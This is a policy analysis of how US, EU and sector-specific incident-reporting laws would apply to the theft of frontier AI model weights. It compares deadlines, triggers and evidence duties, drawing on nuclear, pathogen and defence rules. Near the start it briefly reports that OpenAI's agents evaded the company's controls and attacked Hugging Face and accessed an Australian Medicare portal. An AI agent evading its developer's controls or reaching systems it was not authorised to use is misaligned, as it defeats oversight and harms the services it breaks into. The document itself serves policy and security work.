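| Possible discovery | California, 15 days | New York, 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Late May, when a team saw the activity | Mid-June | Around the end of May |
| 5 July, when OpenAI opened a security incident | 20 July | 8 July |
| 19 July, when the alert sounded | 3 August | 22 July |
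| 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection | 4 August | 23 July |

If the reportable incident was the attack on Hugging Face, it can't have been discovered before 11 July, because it hadn't happened yet. The most natural discovery date is 20 July. But if the incident was the agents' evasion of OpenAI's controls, an OpenAI team had been able to see part of it since late May. A report in mid-June would have come almost a month before the attack.

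The same dispute could arise over stolen weights. An engineer might notice a strange login in May and tell nobody, and the head of security might find the missing logs in July. A law could avoid the dispute by starting the reporting period when any employee or contractor responsible for security learns facts that would make a reasonable person suspect a theft. Delays caused by poor communication between the company's teams would then count against the company.

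### What the victims were told, and when

SB 53 requires developers to report to the state or another suitable authority, but it does not require them to tell the victim of an incident. OpenAI notified Hugging Face promptly once it knew what had happened, making the connection on 20 July and disclosing its role the next day. It also said it was notifying the owners of the other services its agents had used.

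A case involving a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, reportedly moved much more slowly. The access took place in June 2026, and OpenAI became aware of it in August. The Australian government heard about it on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI did, depending on the day in August.

Even 10 days is hard to justify for a first warning to a government about its own health system. OpenAI may have needed time to establish what had been accessed, but the portal's operators had their own logs and could have started checking them on the first day with only a notice naming the portal and the approximate dates. The operators of a hospital or power grid would need an equally early warning if someone attacked them with a stolen model.

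The main difference between the two cases may be that Hugging Face had already found and publicly disclosed the break-in, so OpenAI could match its investigators' findings to a known victim. Victims who don't know about an intrusion depend entirely on the developer to tell them, so a reporting law should give them a right to notice.

### How much a required report would have added

The questions Arnold and Llerena wanted OpenAI to answer include how long it took to detect and stop the breach, whether similar incidents had happened before, how quickly OpenAI told those affected, and whether any harm was continuing. The four items California requires would have answered few of these questions.

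OpenAI's voluntary August report disclosed much more than the law would have required, including embarrassing facts about the warning signs in May. But a company that reports voluntarily chooses what to include and when to publish. Arnold and Llerena point out that it also attracts more scrutiny than a company that keeps quiet. They want agencies to have the power to set detailed reporting rules and to investigate after an incident.

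California's agencies don't have that power over the definition of an incident. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of terms such as "frontier model" and "frontier developer", but it doesn't have to review "critical safety incident". The legislature would have to pass a new act to remove the injury requirement for stolen weights. It could delete the words "that results in death or bodily injury", but it would then need another way to exclude harmless access.

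### If a federal rule replaces the state laws

Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, and it violates SB 53 if it fails to meet that standard. The federal standard doesn't have to require any report to California.

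Anthropic's proposed federal rule would be stricter than SB 53 on theft because it covers stolen weights whether or not they have caused harm. If Congress adopted the rule and California designated it, a developer could satisfy both the federal rule and SB 53 by sending one report to the federal government. California could get the details from the federal government if the federal rule allowed it.

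Congress could also override the state laws without replacing them with anything as strict. By its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts (displaces) it. Overriding the state laws would do little to weaken protection against unreported theft, since they provide little, but it would remove the duty to report injuries and deceptive models.

Federal agencies can already displace part of SB 53, because the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a defence agency required a developer to keep all incidents involving a military model secret, the developer might have to withhold a report from California even after an injury. The state's emergency officials might not learn of a theft, though the agency presumably would.

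Arnold and Llerena want more sharing between governments and criticise state laws that restrict what an agency can pass on about companies' internal use of AI. They note that Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission and member states to share confidential information with non-EU countries under suitable agreements. With such an agreement, a report of stolen weights that reached the Commission within five days could reach the US federal government well before any state was entitled to one.

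## General breach laws that may already cover stolen weights

The state AI laws generally require a report of stolen weights only after someone has been hurt. Developers and their cloud providers may also have to obey older, broader cybersecurity laws. Lawmakers wrote these to protect shareholders, power grids, banks and personal data, but some cover the theft of any valuable secret.

A simple test case is a theft in which an intruder copies the secret weights of a frontier model from a cloud provider's machines. The intruder takes no customer records and demands no ransom, and the developer's service keeps running.

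### Form 8-K: telling shareholders

American listed companies announce important events on Form 8-K. The SEC (2023), the American securities regulator, added Item 1.05 to the form for cybersecurity incidents. A company must describe an incident within four business days of determining that it is material, meaning there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important.

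The definition covers any unauthorised occurrence that jeopardises the confidentiality of a company's systems or the information in them, even if no personal data is involved. It includes systems the company uses but doesn't own, so Meta couldn't leave out a theft just because it happened at CoreWeave. Some companies asked the SEC for an exemption or extra time when the breach was at a supplier. The SEC refused both, but a company has to disclose only what it knows or can reasonably find out.

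Item 1.05 applies to companies that file reports under the Securities Exchange Act, such as Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon. A private developer does not have to give shareholders this notice. Anthropic has published a prospectus, and the duty applies to it once its registration takes effect.

Foreign companies listed in the United States, such as Alibaba, use Form 6-K instead. The Form 6-K duty is much weaker than Item 1.05, although SIFMA (2026), a trade association for the securities industry, calls the two similar. A foreign company has to furnish only what it discloses or publicises elsewhere, so if it has told nobody, it may have nothing to furnish.

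CoreWeave is listed too, so it might have to announce a theft from OpenAI even though OpenAI would have no duty to do so. CoreWeave's lawyers could object that the definition covers systems organised to handle "the registrant's information", while the rented machines hold OpenAI's. That objection would fail if the intruder entered through CoreWeave's own management software. CoreWeave would then have to judge whether its shareholders would care about the theft, and they probably would if the company might lose one of its largest customers as a result.

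Materiality is a poor measure of how dangerous a stolen model is. A $2 billion loss would matter a great deal to shareholders in a company worth $50 billion, and perhaps very little to shareholders in one worth $3 trillion. The SEC also wants companies to consider qualitative factors, such as reputational damage, but a model that is good at designing pathogens and brings in little revenue could still fall below the threshold.

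The filing deadline also starts only when the company decides that the incident is material. It must decide "without unreasonable delay after discovery", but there is no fixed number of days. If a developer discovers the theft on Monday 2 March and finds it material on Monday 16 March, its filing is due on Friday 20 March, 18 days after discovery. The European code would have required a report by 7 March.

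Several companies wanted the four-day filing period to begin only once they had contained the incident. The SEC was right to reject the idea. Nobody can recall a stolen copy of the weights, so a company might never have had to file.

An SEC filing can contain few useful facts. The SEC's first draft of the rule would have required companies to disclose when they discovered the incident, whether it was continuing and whether anyone had stolen data. Companies objected that these details would help attackers, and the final rule requires only the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, plus its likely impact on the company. It also lacks the separate entry for lost intellectual property that some commenters wanted, which would have suited stolen weights well.

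Valdetero and van Wengen (2025), in *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends*, counted 41 companies that had disclosed incidents on Form 8-K since April 2024. Only 15 used Item 1.05, which is for incidents the company has found material, while the other 26 used Item 8.01, which is voluntary.

### Keeping a theft out of the news for 120 days

Under the SEC's rule, a company can delay the filing only if the Attorney General tells the agency in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The delay can last up to 30 days and be extended by up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, a final extension of up to 60 days is available, but only on national security grounds. Any delay beyond the 120-day total would need approval from the SEC itself.

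The company has to move quickly to get a delay. The Department of Justice (2023) tells companies to contact the FBI immediately, with a concise account of why disclosure would be dangerous. According to SEC staff guidance reproduced by PwC, asking for a delay doesn't extend the deadline. If the Attorney General hasn't written to the SEC by the fourth business day, the company must file.

The theft of a dangerous model should be a strong candidate for a delay. Requesting one also usefully alerts the FBI to the theft. Item 1.05 doesn't otherwise require a company to tell any security agency, and the SEC gets the filing at the same time as the public, including the thief.

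Item 1.05 may not last. SEC chair Paul Atkins invited comments by 13 April 2026 on the agency's wider disclosure rules, with the aim of avoiding immaterial disclosures (Atkins, 2026, *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*). Five banking and securities associations responded by urging the SEC to rescind Item 1.05 (Gharia, 2026, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*). The duty was still in force in September, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*.

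The opponents have one argument that applies well to weights. While the SEC was drafting the rule, Senator Rob Portman told it that public filings would undercut a new law under which companies report to the government in confidence. Officials can do more about a stolen model if they hear about the theft before the public does, but four years later that law still isn't in operation.

### CIRCIA: a 72-hour rule that hasn't started

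The law Portman had in mind is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). It would require companies in 16 sectors to report serious incidents to CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. They would also have to report any ransom payment within 24 hours of the payment.

None of this is mandatory until CISA's final rule takes effect, and CISA sent that rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House Review* (2026) reported that it was still under review on 11 November. On 1 December, McDermott Will & Schulte's *2027 Privacy And Data Security Horizon Scan* (2026) forecast that the rule would be published around the turn of the year and take effect at least 60 days later. If CISA published it on 1 January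 2027 with a 60-day wait, it would take effect on 2 March.

The final rule's text is not yet public, so we can only assess the 2024 draft, which would probably cover the theft. According to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), the draft applies when an incident actually jeopardises the confidentiality of information and is "substantial", which includes a substantial loss of confidentiality. Losing the only secret copy of a frontier model should meet that test, even though no system stopped working. The draft also covers unauthorised access to nonpublic information through a compromised cloud provider, which is how the intruder got in.

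Whether a developer is covered is less certain. Information technology is one of the 16 sectors, and the largest developers are far too big for the small-business exemption. But according to Mondaq, CISA relied on old sector descriptions, many from 2015, that were not written to define who must obey a regulation. It would be strange to leave out an AI developer, since it sells software and computing services, but a big cloud provider fits the sector more easily.

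CISA estimated that the draft would cover about 316,000 entities. Industry complained about the scope, the cost and the overlap with other federal reporting, and CISA has said it is considering the comments. If CISA narrows the definition of a covered entity, it could accidentally exclude AI developers, since the complaints were mostly about other businesses. Naming frontier model developers in the final rule would prevent that.

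CIRCIA suits stolen weights better than Item 1.05 does. Reports stay confidential, federal agencies can share them for investigations, and CISA may publish what it learns only in anonymised form, so CISA could warn a cloud provider's other customers without naming the victim. CoreWeave's contract with Meta makes it hard for CoreWeave to give such a warning itself.

If a thief threatened to publish the weights and the developer paid a ransom, CIRCIA could also require the developer to report the payment within 24 hours. The law's definition of a ransomware attack includes compromising the confidentiality of data to extort money, so the thief wouldn't have to lock any files. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) adds that the draft rule covers such payments even when the attack isn't serious enough to report.

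CISA takes voluntary reports from any organisation, so a developer can report without waiting for the rule. On 9 November, CISA introduced a more detailed form with questions about hacking techniques, social engineering and insiders.

### NIS2: 24 hours for cloud providers in Europe

The European Union's NIS2 directive is the general law most likely to require a report of the test theft today. It covers medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, and its deadlines come in three steps:

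1. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, the organisation sends an early warning, saying whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected.
2. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it sends a first assessment of the severity and impact, with any technical traces of the intruder.
3. Within a month of that second notice, it sends a final report with the likely cause and the measures it has taken.

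Organisations report to a national authority or computer emergency team, which must reply within 24 hours of the early warning where possible, and offer guidance if asked. Under the directive, notifying doesn't in itself increase an organisation's liability. Anthropic's terms for contractors lack this protection.

Cloud providers and data centre operators are on the list of sectors, and a 2024 European Commission regulation defines when their incidents are significant. A cloud provider's incident is significant if a suspected malicious act has compromised the confidentiality of data stored or processed in connection with its service. The data need not be personal, so a host that discovers someone has copied a customer's weights should send its early warning within 24 hours.

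The answer is less clear if the machines are in Texas and the customer is American. NIS2 applies to organisations that provide services in the EU, and a large cloud company may run its European business through a separate legal entity. The American entity could argue that a theft in Texas had nothing to do with the company's European service.

The list does not name AI developers, but one might still qualify as a cloud computing provider. The directive treats online software as a form of cloud computing, and a developer's API customers draw on a large, shared pool of machines, using more or less of it as they need. A developer could argue that it sells answers rather than access to computing resources. That argument is weaker for Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which develop models and also run large clouds.

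A developer that does qualify would find it hard to avoid reporting, because the same regulation makes an incident significant if it has caused, or could cause, the exfiltration of the organisation's trade secrets. Secret weights easily meet the EU's definition of a trade secret: they are valuable because they are secret, and the developer takes steps to keep them secret.

The Commission would have had no reason to include trade secrets if only interruptions of service counted. That weakens the best remaining argument for excluding theft, which is that the directive refers to incidents with a significant impact on the "provision" of services, and a theft interrupts nothing.

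This trigger is much stronger than the AI Act's, which depends on later harm. The deadline is also shorter than the five days in the Code of Practice. The weakness is that NIS2 is a directive, which each country has to write into its own law. Many countries missed the 17 October 2024 deadline for doing so, so a provider has to check the law where it has its main European establishment.

### The Cyber Resilience Act: apps, but not usually the model

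Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of connected hardware and software to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products and severe incidents that affect their products' security. In either case, they must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The final report on an incident is due within a month of the fuller notice, and the final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Most of the Act's other duties don't apply until December 2027.

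A desktop chat program, a coding tool and a household robot all count as products, but a service that people use only through a website generally doesn't. The Act also covers remote processing that a product needs to work, if the manufacturer is responsible for it, so the servers behind a chat app may be covered as part of the app.

The weights sit on those servers, but stealing them doesn't obviously damage the app. An incident is severe if it could impair the product's ability to protect sensitive data or important functions, or put malicious code into the product or its users' systems. The thief in the test did neither. A regulator might answer that the thief can now practise attacks on the copy and use them against the app's users. That danger is real but indirect, and a developer could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report.

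The Act applies far more clearly to the tampered Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace in October 2026 than to stolen weights, even though the extension was up for only 11 hours and the loss of a frontier model is permanent. The extension could put malicious code on users' computers, so if Cursor sells its tool in the EU, the company probably had 24 hours to send an early warning.

This law could still help after a theft of weights by requiring other companies to act. If the thief used an unknown flaw in a commercial firewall, its manufacturer would have to report the flaw within 24 hours of learning that someone had exploited it, and would also have to inform affected users. The developer should therefore tell the manufacturer how the thief got in, which starts the 24-hour deadline and can help protect other companies that use the same firewall.

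### GDPR Article 33: what a supplier's notice should contain

Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, is the model for many supplier contracts. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on its behalf. A processor must notify the controller "without undue delay" after becoming aware of a personal data breach. The controller then generally has 72 hours to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours.

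A theft of model weights has to be reported as a personal data breach only if the weights contain personal data. They may, because a model can memorise names, addresses and other details from its training text. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data can't be presumed anonymous. Whether it is anonymous depends on how likely it is that someone could extract the data. A thief who has the weights can keep trying indefinitely, without a filter to block the output.

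A developer that has always said its model contains no personal data would be reluctant to report a theft under Article 33, because the report would undermine that claim. Article 33 therefore shouldn't be the main safeguard for weights.

It is more useful as a template. The controller's notice to the regulator must include at least:

- the nature of the breach, with the approximate number of people and records where possible
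- a contact point
- the likely consequences
- the measures taken or proposed

Strictly, this list doesn't apply to the processor's notice. But the controller can't complete its own notice without these facts, and OpenAI's supplier terms refer to the details that data protection law requires. A clause on weights could keep the structure but replace the number of people and records with the model's name, the volume copied and whether the thief has the key.

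Two other parts of Article 33 are worth copying. The controller may send information in phases, and it must give reasons for the delay if it takes longer than 72 hours to give notice. Mixpanel never published the date on which it first told OpenAI about its breach. A clause that required suppliers to explain late notices would make them put such dates in writing.

A clause on weights needs to give the partner a deadline in hours instead of "without undue delay." Regulators generally treat the controller as becoming aware of a breach when the processor tells it, so a slow processor delays the start of the controller's 72 hours.

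### The American bank rule: whom to call

Since May 2022, American banking regulators have required banks to report an incident within 36 hours of determining that it has materially disrupted their operations or an important business line, or is reasonably likely to. The rule also requires banks' outside technology providers to notify each affected bank "as soon as possible" after determining that an incident has disrupted their services for four hours or more, or is reasonably likely to.

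The test theft wouldn't trigger the rule, because the model would keep working normally for every bank that used it. The response to the theft might trigger it, though. If the developer took the model offline for six hours to shut out the intruder, and the model was part of a service the rule covers, the developer would have to tell the banks about the outage but not about the theft.

The rule's trigger is useless for weights, but its notification procedure is good. The provider notifies a contact the bank has chosen in advance. If the bank hasn't named one, the provider notifies the chief executive and the chief information officer, or two people with comparable responsibilities. The rule prescribes no form or minimum content for this first notice, and a phone call is enough. CoreWeave's emails to OpenAI count as received only after 24 hours, so a clause on weights would benefit from naming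 a contact who can be reached by phone, and a substitute.

The provider can also apply the four-hour test without knowing how the bank was using the service. A volume threshold for outbound transfers would let a cloud provider report a possible theft in the same way.

The provider must notify every affected bank, and no bank can forbid it from notifying the others. Developers that share a cloud provider could agree to the same arrangement.

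### Would the theft have to be reported?

The table shows how each law applies to the test theft, in which someone copies secret weights from a cloud provider but takes no customer records, demands no ransom and causes no interruption.

| Law | Answer | Reason | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Depends | Covers any secret information, but only at listed companies and only if shareholders would consider the theft important | Four business days after the finding of materiality |
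| CIRCIA | No, not yet | The final rule isn't in force; the 2024 draft would probably cover the theft | 72 hours from reasonable belief, once in force |
| NIS2, cloud provider | Yes, for services in the EU | A suspected malicious breach of the confidentiality of data in its service is significant | 24 hours from awareness |
| NIS2, developer | Depends | Theft of its trade secrets is significant, but only if its service counts as cloud computing or another listed activity | 24 hours from awareness |
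| Cyber Resilience Act | Depends, usually no | Covers products and flaws in them; stealing weights from a server may not affect a product's security | 24 hours from awareness |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Depends | Applies only if someone could extract personal data from the weights | "Without undue delay" for the processor, then 72 hours for the controller |
| US bank rule | No | The theft doesn't disrupt banking | 36 hours for banks; "as soon as possible" for their providers |

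## How theft is reported for nuclear material, pathogens and defence information

Lawmakers wrote general breach laws for other losses, so these laws cover stolen weights largely by accident. American regulators have had longer to think about the theft of nuclear material, pathogens and defence information, which are all dangerous in the wrong hands. Their rules require a theft to be reported even if nobody has been hurt, whereas California's law for stolen weights requires a report only if someone has been injured. The rules for these three categories differ considerably in how soon the report is due and what happens to the evidence.

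### Nuclear material: an hour to report a theft

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American nuclear power plants and the companies that hold nuclear material. Its licensees used to have one hour to report any physical security event. The NRC's *Enhanced Weapons, Firearms Background Checks, and Security Event Notifications* (2023) replaced that limit with deadlines that depend on the event and gave licensees until 8 January 2024 to comply.

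The new deadlines are in section 73.1200 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (*Security Notifications, Reports, and Recordkeeping*, 2023). The last row of the table comes from section 73.1210.

| Deadline | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | The licensee starts a security response to an actual or imminent attack, or officials warn it of one expected within 12 hours |
| 1 hour | There is reason to believe that someone has stolen nuclear material, tried to or threatened to; a shipment of the most dangerous category is lost |
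| 4 hours | An unauthorised person enters a protected area or tries to; the licensee finds a new weakness that could defeat its defences; a less dangerous shipment is lost |
| 8 hours | A security failure could let someone in unnoticed, and the licensee has not put a substitute measure in place in time |
| 24 hours | For lesser failures, the licensee makes an entry in its own records and does not call the NRC |

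"Reason to believe" is a low threshold. A licensee that finds a broken seal and a missing container has to call before it finishes its investigation. CoreWeave's contracts with OpenAI and Meta set a higher threshold, because they require notice only when an incident has actually occurred.

The licensee reports by telephone, using any method that ensures the NRC receives the message in time. If its secure line is down, it must call on an ordinary one and leave out classified details. An AI developer with an intruder in its email system would need a similar rule, because the intruder could read an emailed notice.

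In the call due within 15 minutes about an attack on a facility, the licensee has to tell the NRC only the facility's name, the type of attack, and whether the attack is imminent, in progress or neutralised. The licensee may call the local police first. The NRC can then ask it to keep the line open with someone knowledgeable on it. The status of the attack would also be very useful in a notice about weights, but CoreWeave's contracts don't require it.

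The licensee must send a written report within 60 days of the call. The report must give the date and time of the event and of its discovery, the root cause, any human error, any relevant earlier events, and the repairs with their dates. If important new information turns up, the licensee sends a complete replacement with the changes marked, so officials don't have to combine several partial updates.

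A licensee whose report turns out to be wrong can telephone again to retract it and explain why. If it hasn't yet sent the written report, it no longer has to. Any rule that requires reports on suspicion needs a similar way to retract them, because some suspicions will be mistaken.

### Information stolen from nuclear sites

The NRC's physical rules cover objects. Its rule on cyberattacks against nuclear plants, section 73.77, mostly concerns an attack's effects on the plant, so it may not fit a theft of weights much better. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Cyber security event notifications* gives a plant one hour to report an attack that harmed its safety, security or emergency functions, and four hours to report one that could have done so. An attack that only copied files might trigger neither deadline.

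Two other parts of the rule are better suited to weights. A plant has four hours to report a suspected or actual cyberattack by someone with physical or electronic access to its protected systems, a category that would cover many insiders. It has eight hours to report behaviour that may indicate intelligence gathering for an attack. An AI developer could likewise report an engineer caught copying files slightly sooner than a stranger asking its contractors where the weights are.

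The closest nuclear parallel to the theft of model weights is a rule on classified information held by licensees. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports* (1999), licensees have one hour to report a suspected violation of the laws on classified information, including theft, and 30 days to confirm it in writing. They record lesser losses in a log and send a copy to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission every month.

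The one-hour deadline runs from "the event" rather than its discovery. Read literally, the wording means that a licensee that discovers on Tuesday morning that someone copied a document on Monday night has already missed the deadline. Regulators presumably don't enforce it that way, but a clause on model weights shouldn't repeat the wording, since a developer may not notice a theft for months.

### Pathogens: reporting a missing vial

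The United States keeps a list of "select agents and toxins", such as anthrax, the Ebola virus and ricin, that could seriously threaten people, animals or plants. Laboratories must register to hold them. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the agriculture department's animal and plant health service (APHIS) run the programme.

Section 73.19 of Title 42, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a laboratory that discovers a theft or loss to tell CDC or APHIS immediately, along with the appropriate law enforcement agencies. It must do so even if it has already recovered the material or knows who took it. The first notice, by telephone, fax or email, has five items:

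- the name of the agent and any identifying details, such as the strain
- an estimate of the quantity
- an estimate of when the theft or loss occurred
- the building and room
- the law enforcement agencies that the laboratory has told or intends to tell

This is the best template for a first notice about weights, because a competent person could complete it in a few minutes. The sender would give the model's name and version instead of the strain, and the number of gigabytes as the quantity. The word "estimate" also means that the sender can be imprecise.

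The laboratory must submit a longer form, APHIS/CDC's *Report of a Release/Loss/Theft of a Select Agent or Toxin*, within seven calendar days. For a theft, the form has boxes for forced entry, insider help and unauthorised access, spaces for the contact details of the police and FBI agents involved, and a question about recovery. For a loss, the laboratory also gives the date of its last inventory. It provides a timeline in an appendix. The agencies estimate that the form takes an hour on average, including time to look up records.

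The Federal Select Agent Program defines theft as unauthorised taking and loss as failure to account for the material, so a laboratory that can't find a vial has to report it even with no sign of theft. A recipient must also report immediately if a shipment is more than 48 hours late. The equivalent for weights would be a drive that leaves one data centre and doesn't reach the next, or a copy that auditors can't find.

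The Code of Federal Regulations' *Incident response* requires laboratories to have a written plan for theft, loss, inventory discrepancies and breaches of information systems. They must drill the plan at least once a year and revise it afterwards if necessary. An AI developer could run similar drills with its cloud provider, starting by checking that someone answers the emergency number at weekends.

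### How many reports arrive, and whether they are on time

In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program, which had 230 registered organisations, received nine reports of losses, 273 of releases and none of thefts. *Records Reveal Safety Lapses, Violations at US Labs*, by the American campaign group Judicial Watch, gives the 2019 figures as 13 losses, 219 releases and no thefts, quoting the government's report to Congress.

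Nine losses among 230 organisations is about one for every 26. If 50 companies held secret frontier weights and lost track of copies at the same rate, officials would get about two reports a year. This crude comparison suggests that a duty to report missing copies need not create much paperwork. Broader triggers call for some caution, because there was more than one release for each organisation, including cases in which a worker was exposed but nobody fell ill.

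The lack of known pathogen thefts is less reassuring than it looks, because a dishonest scientist could take a little material from a vial and grow more elsewhere without changing the number of vials. Weights can also be copied without removing the original.

These counts also can't show whether laboratories reported on time. The form itself makes this hard to check, because it asks for the dates of the incident and the first notice but not the date of discovery. Unless the laboratory includes that date in its timeline, an official can't tell whether it called within minutes of discovering the incident or waited a week. The NRC's written report includes the time of discovery, so the NRC can compare it with the time of the call. Publishing the typical gap between discovery and the call each year, without naming anyone, would show whether a one-hour deadline works in practice.

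### Defence contractors: 72 hours, and a copy of the evidence

Companies that handle sensitive but unclassified defence information work under a standard contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012. The Department of Defense's *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024) requires them to report a cyber incident to the department through a website within 72 hours of discovering it.

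The clause defines a "compromise" to include a violation of a system's security policy in which copying to unauthorised media "may have occurred", and a cyber incident to include actions with a potentially adverse effect on a system or the information in it. A contractor that finds an intruder with access to the relevant files therefore can't wait for proof that they were taken before reporting.

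The duties after discovery are the strongest part:

1. The contractor looks for compromised computers, accounts and data, including on other parts of its network that the intruder may have reached.
2. It saves images (exact copies) of all the systems it knows were affected, along with its monitoring and network traffic data, for at least 90 days after it submits the report.
3. It sends any malicious software it has isolated to the department's cybercrime centre.
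4. If the department asks, it gives investigators access to further information or equipment.

A clause like this would have required Fireworks to save images of its affected systems before Notion deleted its files there. The clause still sets no deadline for giving the images to the department.

Contractors must include the clause in subcontracts that involve covered information. According to DoD, subcontractors report directly to the department and pass the report number up the chain to the main contractor. The department should therefore hear within three days of discovery, whichever tier discovers the breach, whereas delays between companies can accumulate under OpenAI's supplier terms. The clause entitles the main contractor to the report number "as soon as practicable", but not to the report.

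The contractor must ensure that any outside cloud provider holding covered information follows the same rules on reporting and evidence. The department may also share what it learns with organisations the incident could affect, including other defence contractors, while limiting details that identify the victim. CoreWeave has no comparable freedom to share incident information under its contract with Meta.

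A company needs a digital certificate approved by the department to file a report. If it waits until after a break-in to apply for the certificate, it will spend part of its 72 hours on paperwork.

### Whether a developer's weights count as defence information

The clause binds a developer only if the developer's contract includes it. Even then, weights must pass two tests to count as "covered defense information".

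One condition is that the information must be technical information with a military or space application and official limits on its release, or belong to another category that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires people to protect. The clause lists software code and data sets as examples of technical information, so model weights could plausibly qualify. But developers usually keep the weights of a general-purpose chatbot secret for commercial reasons, which aren't enough to meet this condition.

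The other test is whether the information is linked to the contract. The department must have marked and supplied it, or the contractor must have developed, used or stored it in support of the work. A general model that answers questions for the army would probably pass this test but fail the previous one. A version that the developer retrained on restricted weapons data for the department would probably pass both.

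The clause also applies to an incident that affects a system holding covered information, whatever else is on that system. Suppose a developer keeps its commercial weights on the same servers as restricted army documents, and a thief breaks in and copies only the weights. The developer would have to report the break-in. If it kept the weights on a separate system, which might be more secure, it might not have to report the same theft to the department. The department could fix this by having the contract list the weights of any model it relies on as covered information.

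### Classified information and possible espionage

Companies cleared to hold classified information must follow *Reporting requirements*, section 117.8 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A company that learns of a security violation must begin a preliminary inquiry immediately. If the inquiry confirms a loss, compromise or suspected compromise, the company must "promptly" send an initial report to the agency that oversees its security. The company sends a final report when the investigation ends.

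The rule sets no deadline in hours, though the overseeing agency can add guidance on timing. The final report must name the person responsible, list any disciplinary action, and explain why the company concluded that information was or wasn't compromised. The same explanation would be valuable in reports about weights, and it would have improved Fireworks' first bulletin.

Naming the employee responsible is a more doubtful practice to copy. Companies must also keep a graduated scale of punishments for careless staff, and an employee who expects to be named in a report as the culprit has a reason to keep quiet. Officials do need the name of a spy, but a developer that wants early warnings from its engineers might treat a promptly admitted mistake more gently.

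Commercial weights don't become classified merely because a government agency uses the model, but a model trained on classified material might be classified. A cleared defence contractor must immediately report any cyber incident on a covered system approved for classified work. That rule would cover weights installed on such a system, even if it didn't cover an identical copy elsewhere.

Another paragraph of the rule requires cleared companies to promptly send the FBI a written report about "actual, probable, or possible espionage" at any of their locations, and doesn't limit this to espionage against classified information. If a cleared AI developer suspects that a foreign intelligence service has copied its commercial weights, there is a good argument that it must tell the FBI. Its lawyers could reply that the rule as a whole exists to protect classified information. The government could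 settle the point with one sentence of guidance, which would be much quicker than passing a law.

### The rules side by side

| Regime | Trigger | First notice | Recipient | Follow-up | Containment and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Reason to believe in a theft, attempt or threat | 1 hour from discovery | NRC | Written report within 60 days of the call | Defensive measures and a call to the police may come first |
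| Classified information at nuclear licensees | Suspected violation of the law, including theft | 1 hour from the event | NRC region and the overseeing security agency | Written confirmation within 30 days | Log of lesser losses |
| Pathogens | Theft or loss, even if since recovered | Immediately on discovery | CDC or APHIS, and law enforcement | Form within 7 days | Written response plan, yearly drill |
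| Unclassified defence information | Cyber incident, including possible copying | 72 hours from discovery | Department of Defense | Access and damage assessment on request | Search for compromise; images kept for 90 days |
| Classified defence work | Loss, compromise or suspected compromise | "Promptly" after a preliminary inquiry | Overseeing security agency; FBI for possible espionage | Final report after the investigation | Inquiry at once, corrective action |

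All of these rules require a theft to be reported, even without proof that it harmed anyone. The pathogen rule applies even if the material has since been recovered.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The most obvious difference between plutonium and model weights is how a theft is discovered. A nuclear licensee can weigh its material and find some missing, but a thief who copies a developer's files leaves the originals in place. An inventory can reveal a stray copy or a missing drive, but developers have to rely mainly on records of who opened the files and how much data left their systems. The pathogen rules are a partial model, because they require laboratories to record who took an agent from storage and when, as well as how much they hold.

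Pathogens are more like weights than plutonium is, because both can be multiplied, though growing a pathogen takes a laboratory and some skill, and copying weights takes neither. If police recover all the stolen plutonium, the danger from that theft is over, but if they seize a drive of stolen weights, other copies may remain. Instead of a yes-or-no question about recovery, a form for weights should have fields for the locations of known copies and any evidence of others.

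The authorities also know who holds plutonium and anthrax, because nobody may hold them without permission. They can inspect a laboratory and suspend its registration if it conceals a loss. Most model weights, however, need no licence, and developers publish many models for anyone to download. An agency that wanted reports of stolen weights would first have to decide which models matter and find out which companies hold copies.

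The NRC's rule on reporting attempts would also be hard to apply to AI developers. Few people try to break into a nuclear plant, so the NRC can reasonably ask for a call each time, but companies on the internet face attempted logins all day. If AI developers had to report every attempt to steal their weights within an hour, officials would soon stop reading the reports. A sensible rule would cover attempts only once the intruder had got into a system that holds the weights or their keys.

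### Whether to treat weights like plutonium

The theft of model weights arguably warrants similar treatment because the thief's gain can be permanent and officials can do the most before anyone uses what was stolen. Regulators accepted this reasoning for pathogens, even though a missing vial is usually harmless. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars should also be able to report the loss of its best model immediately, since a university laboratory can do so for a lost vial.

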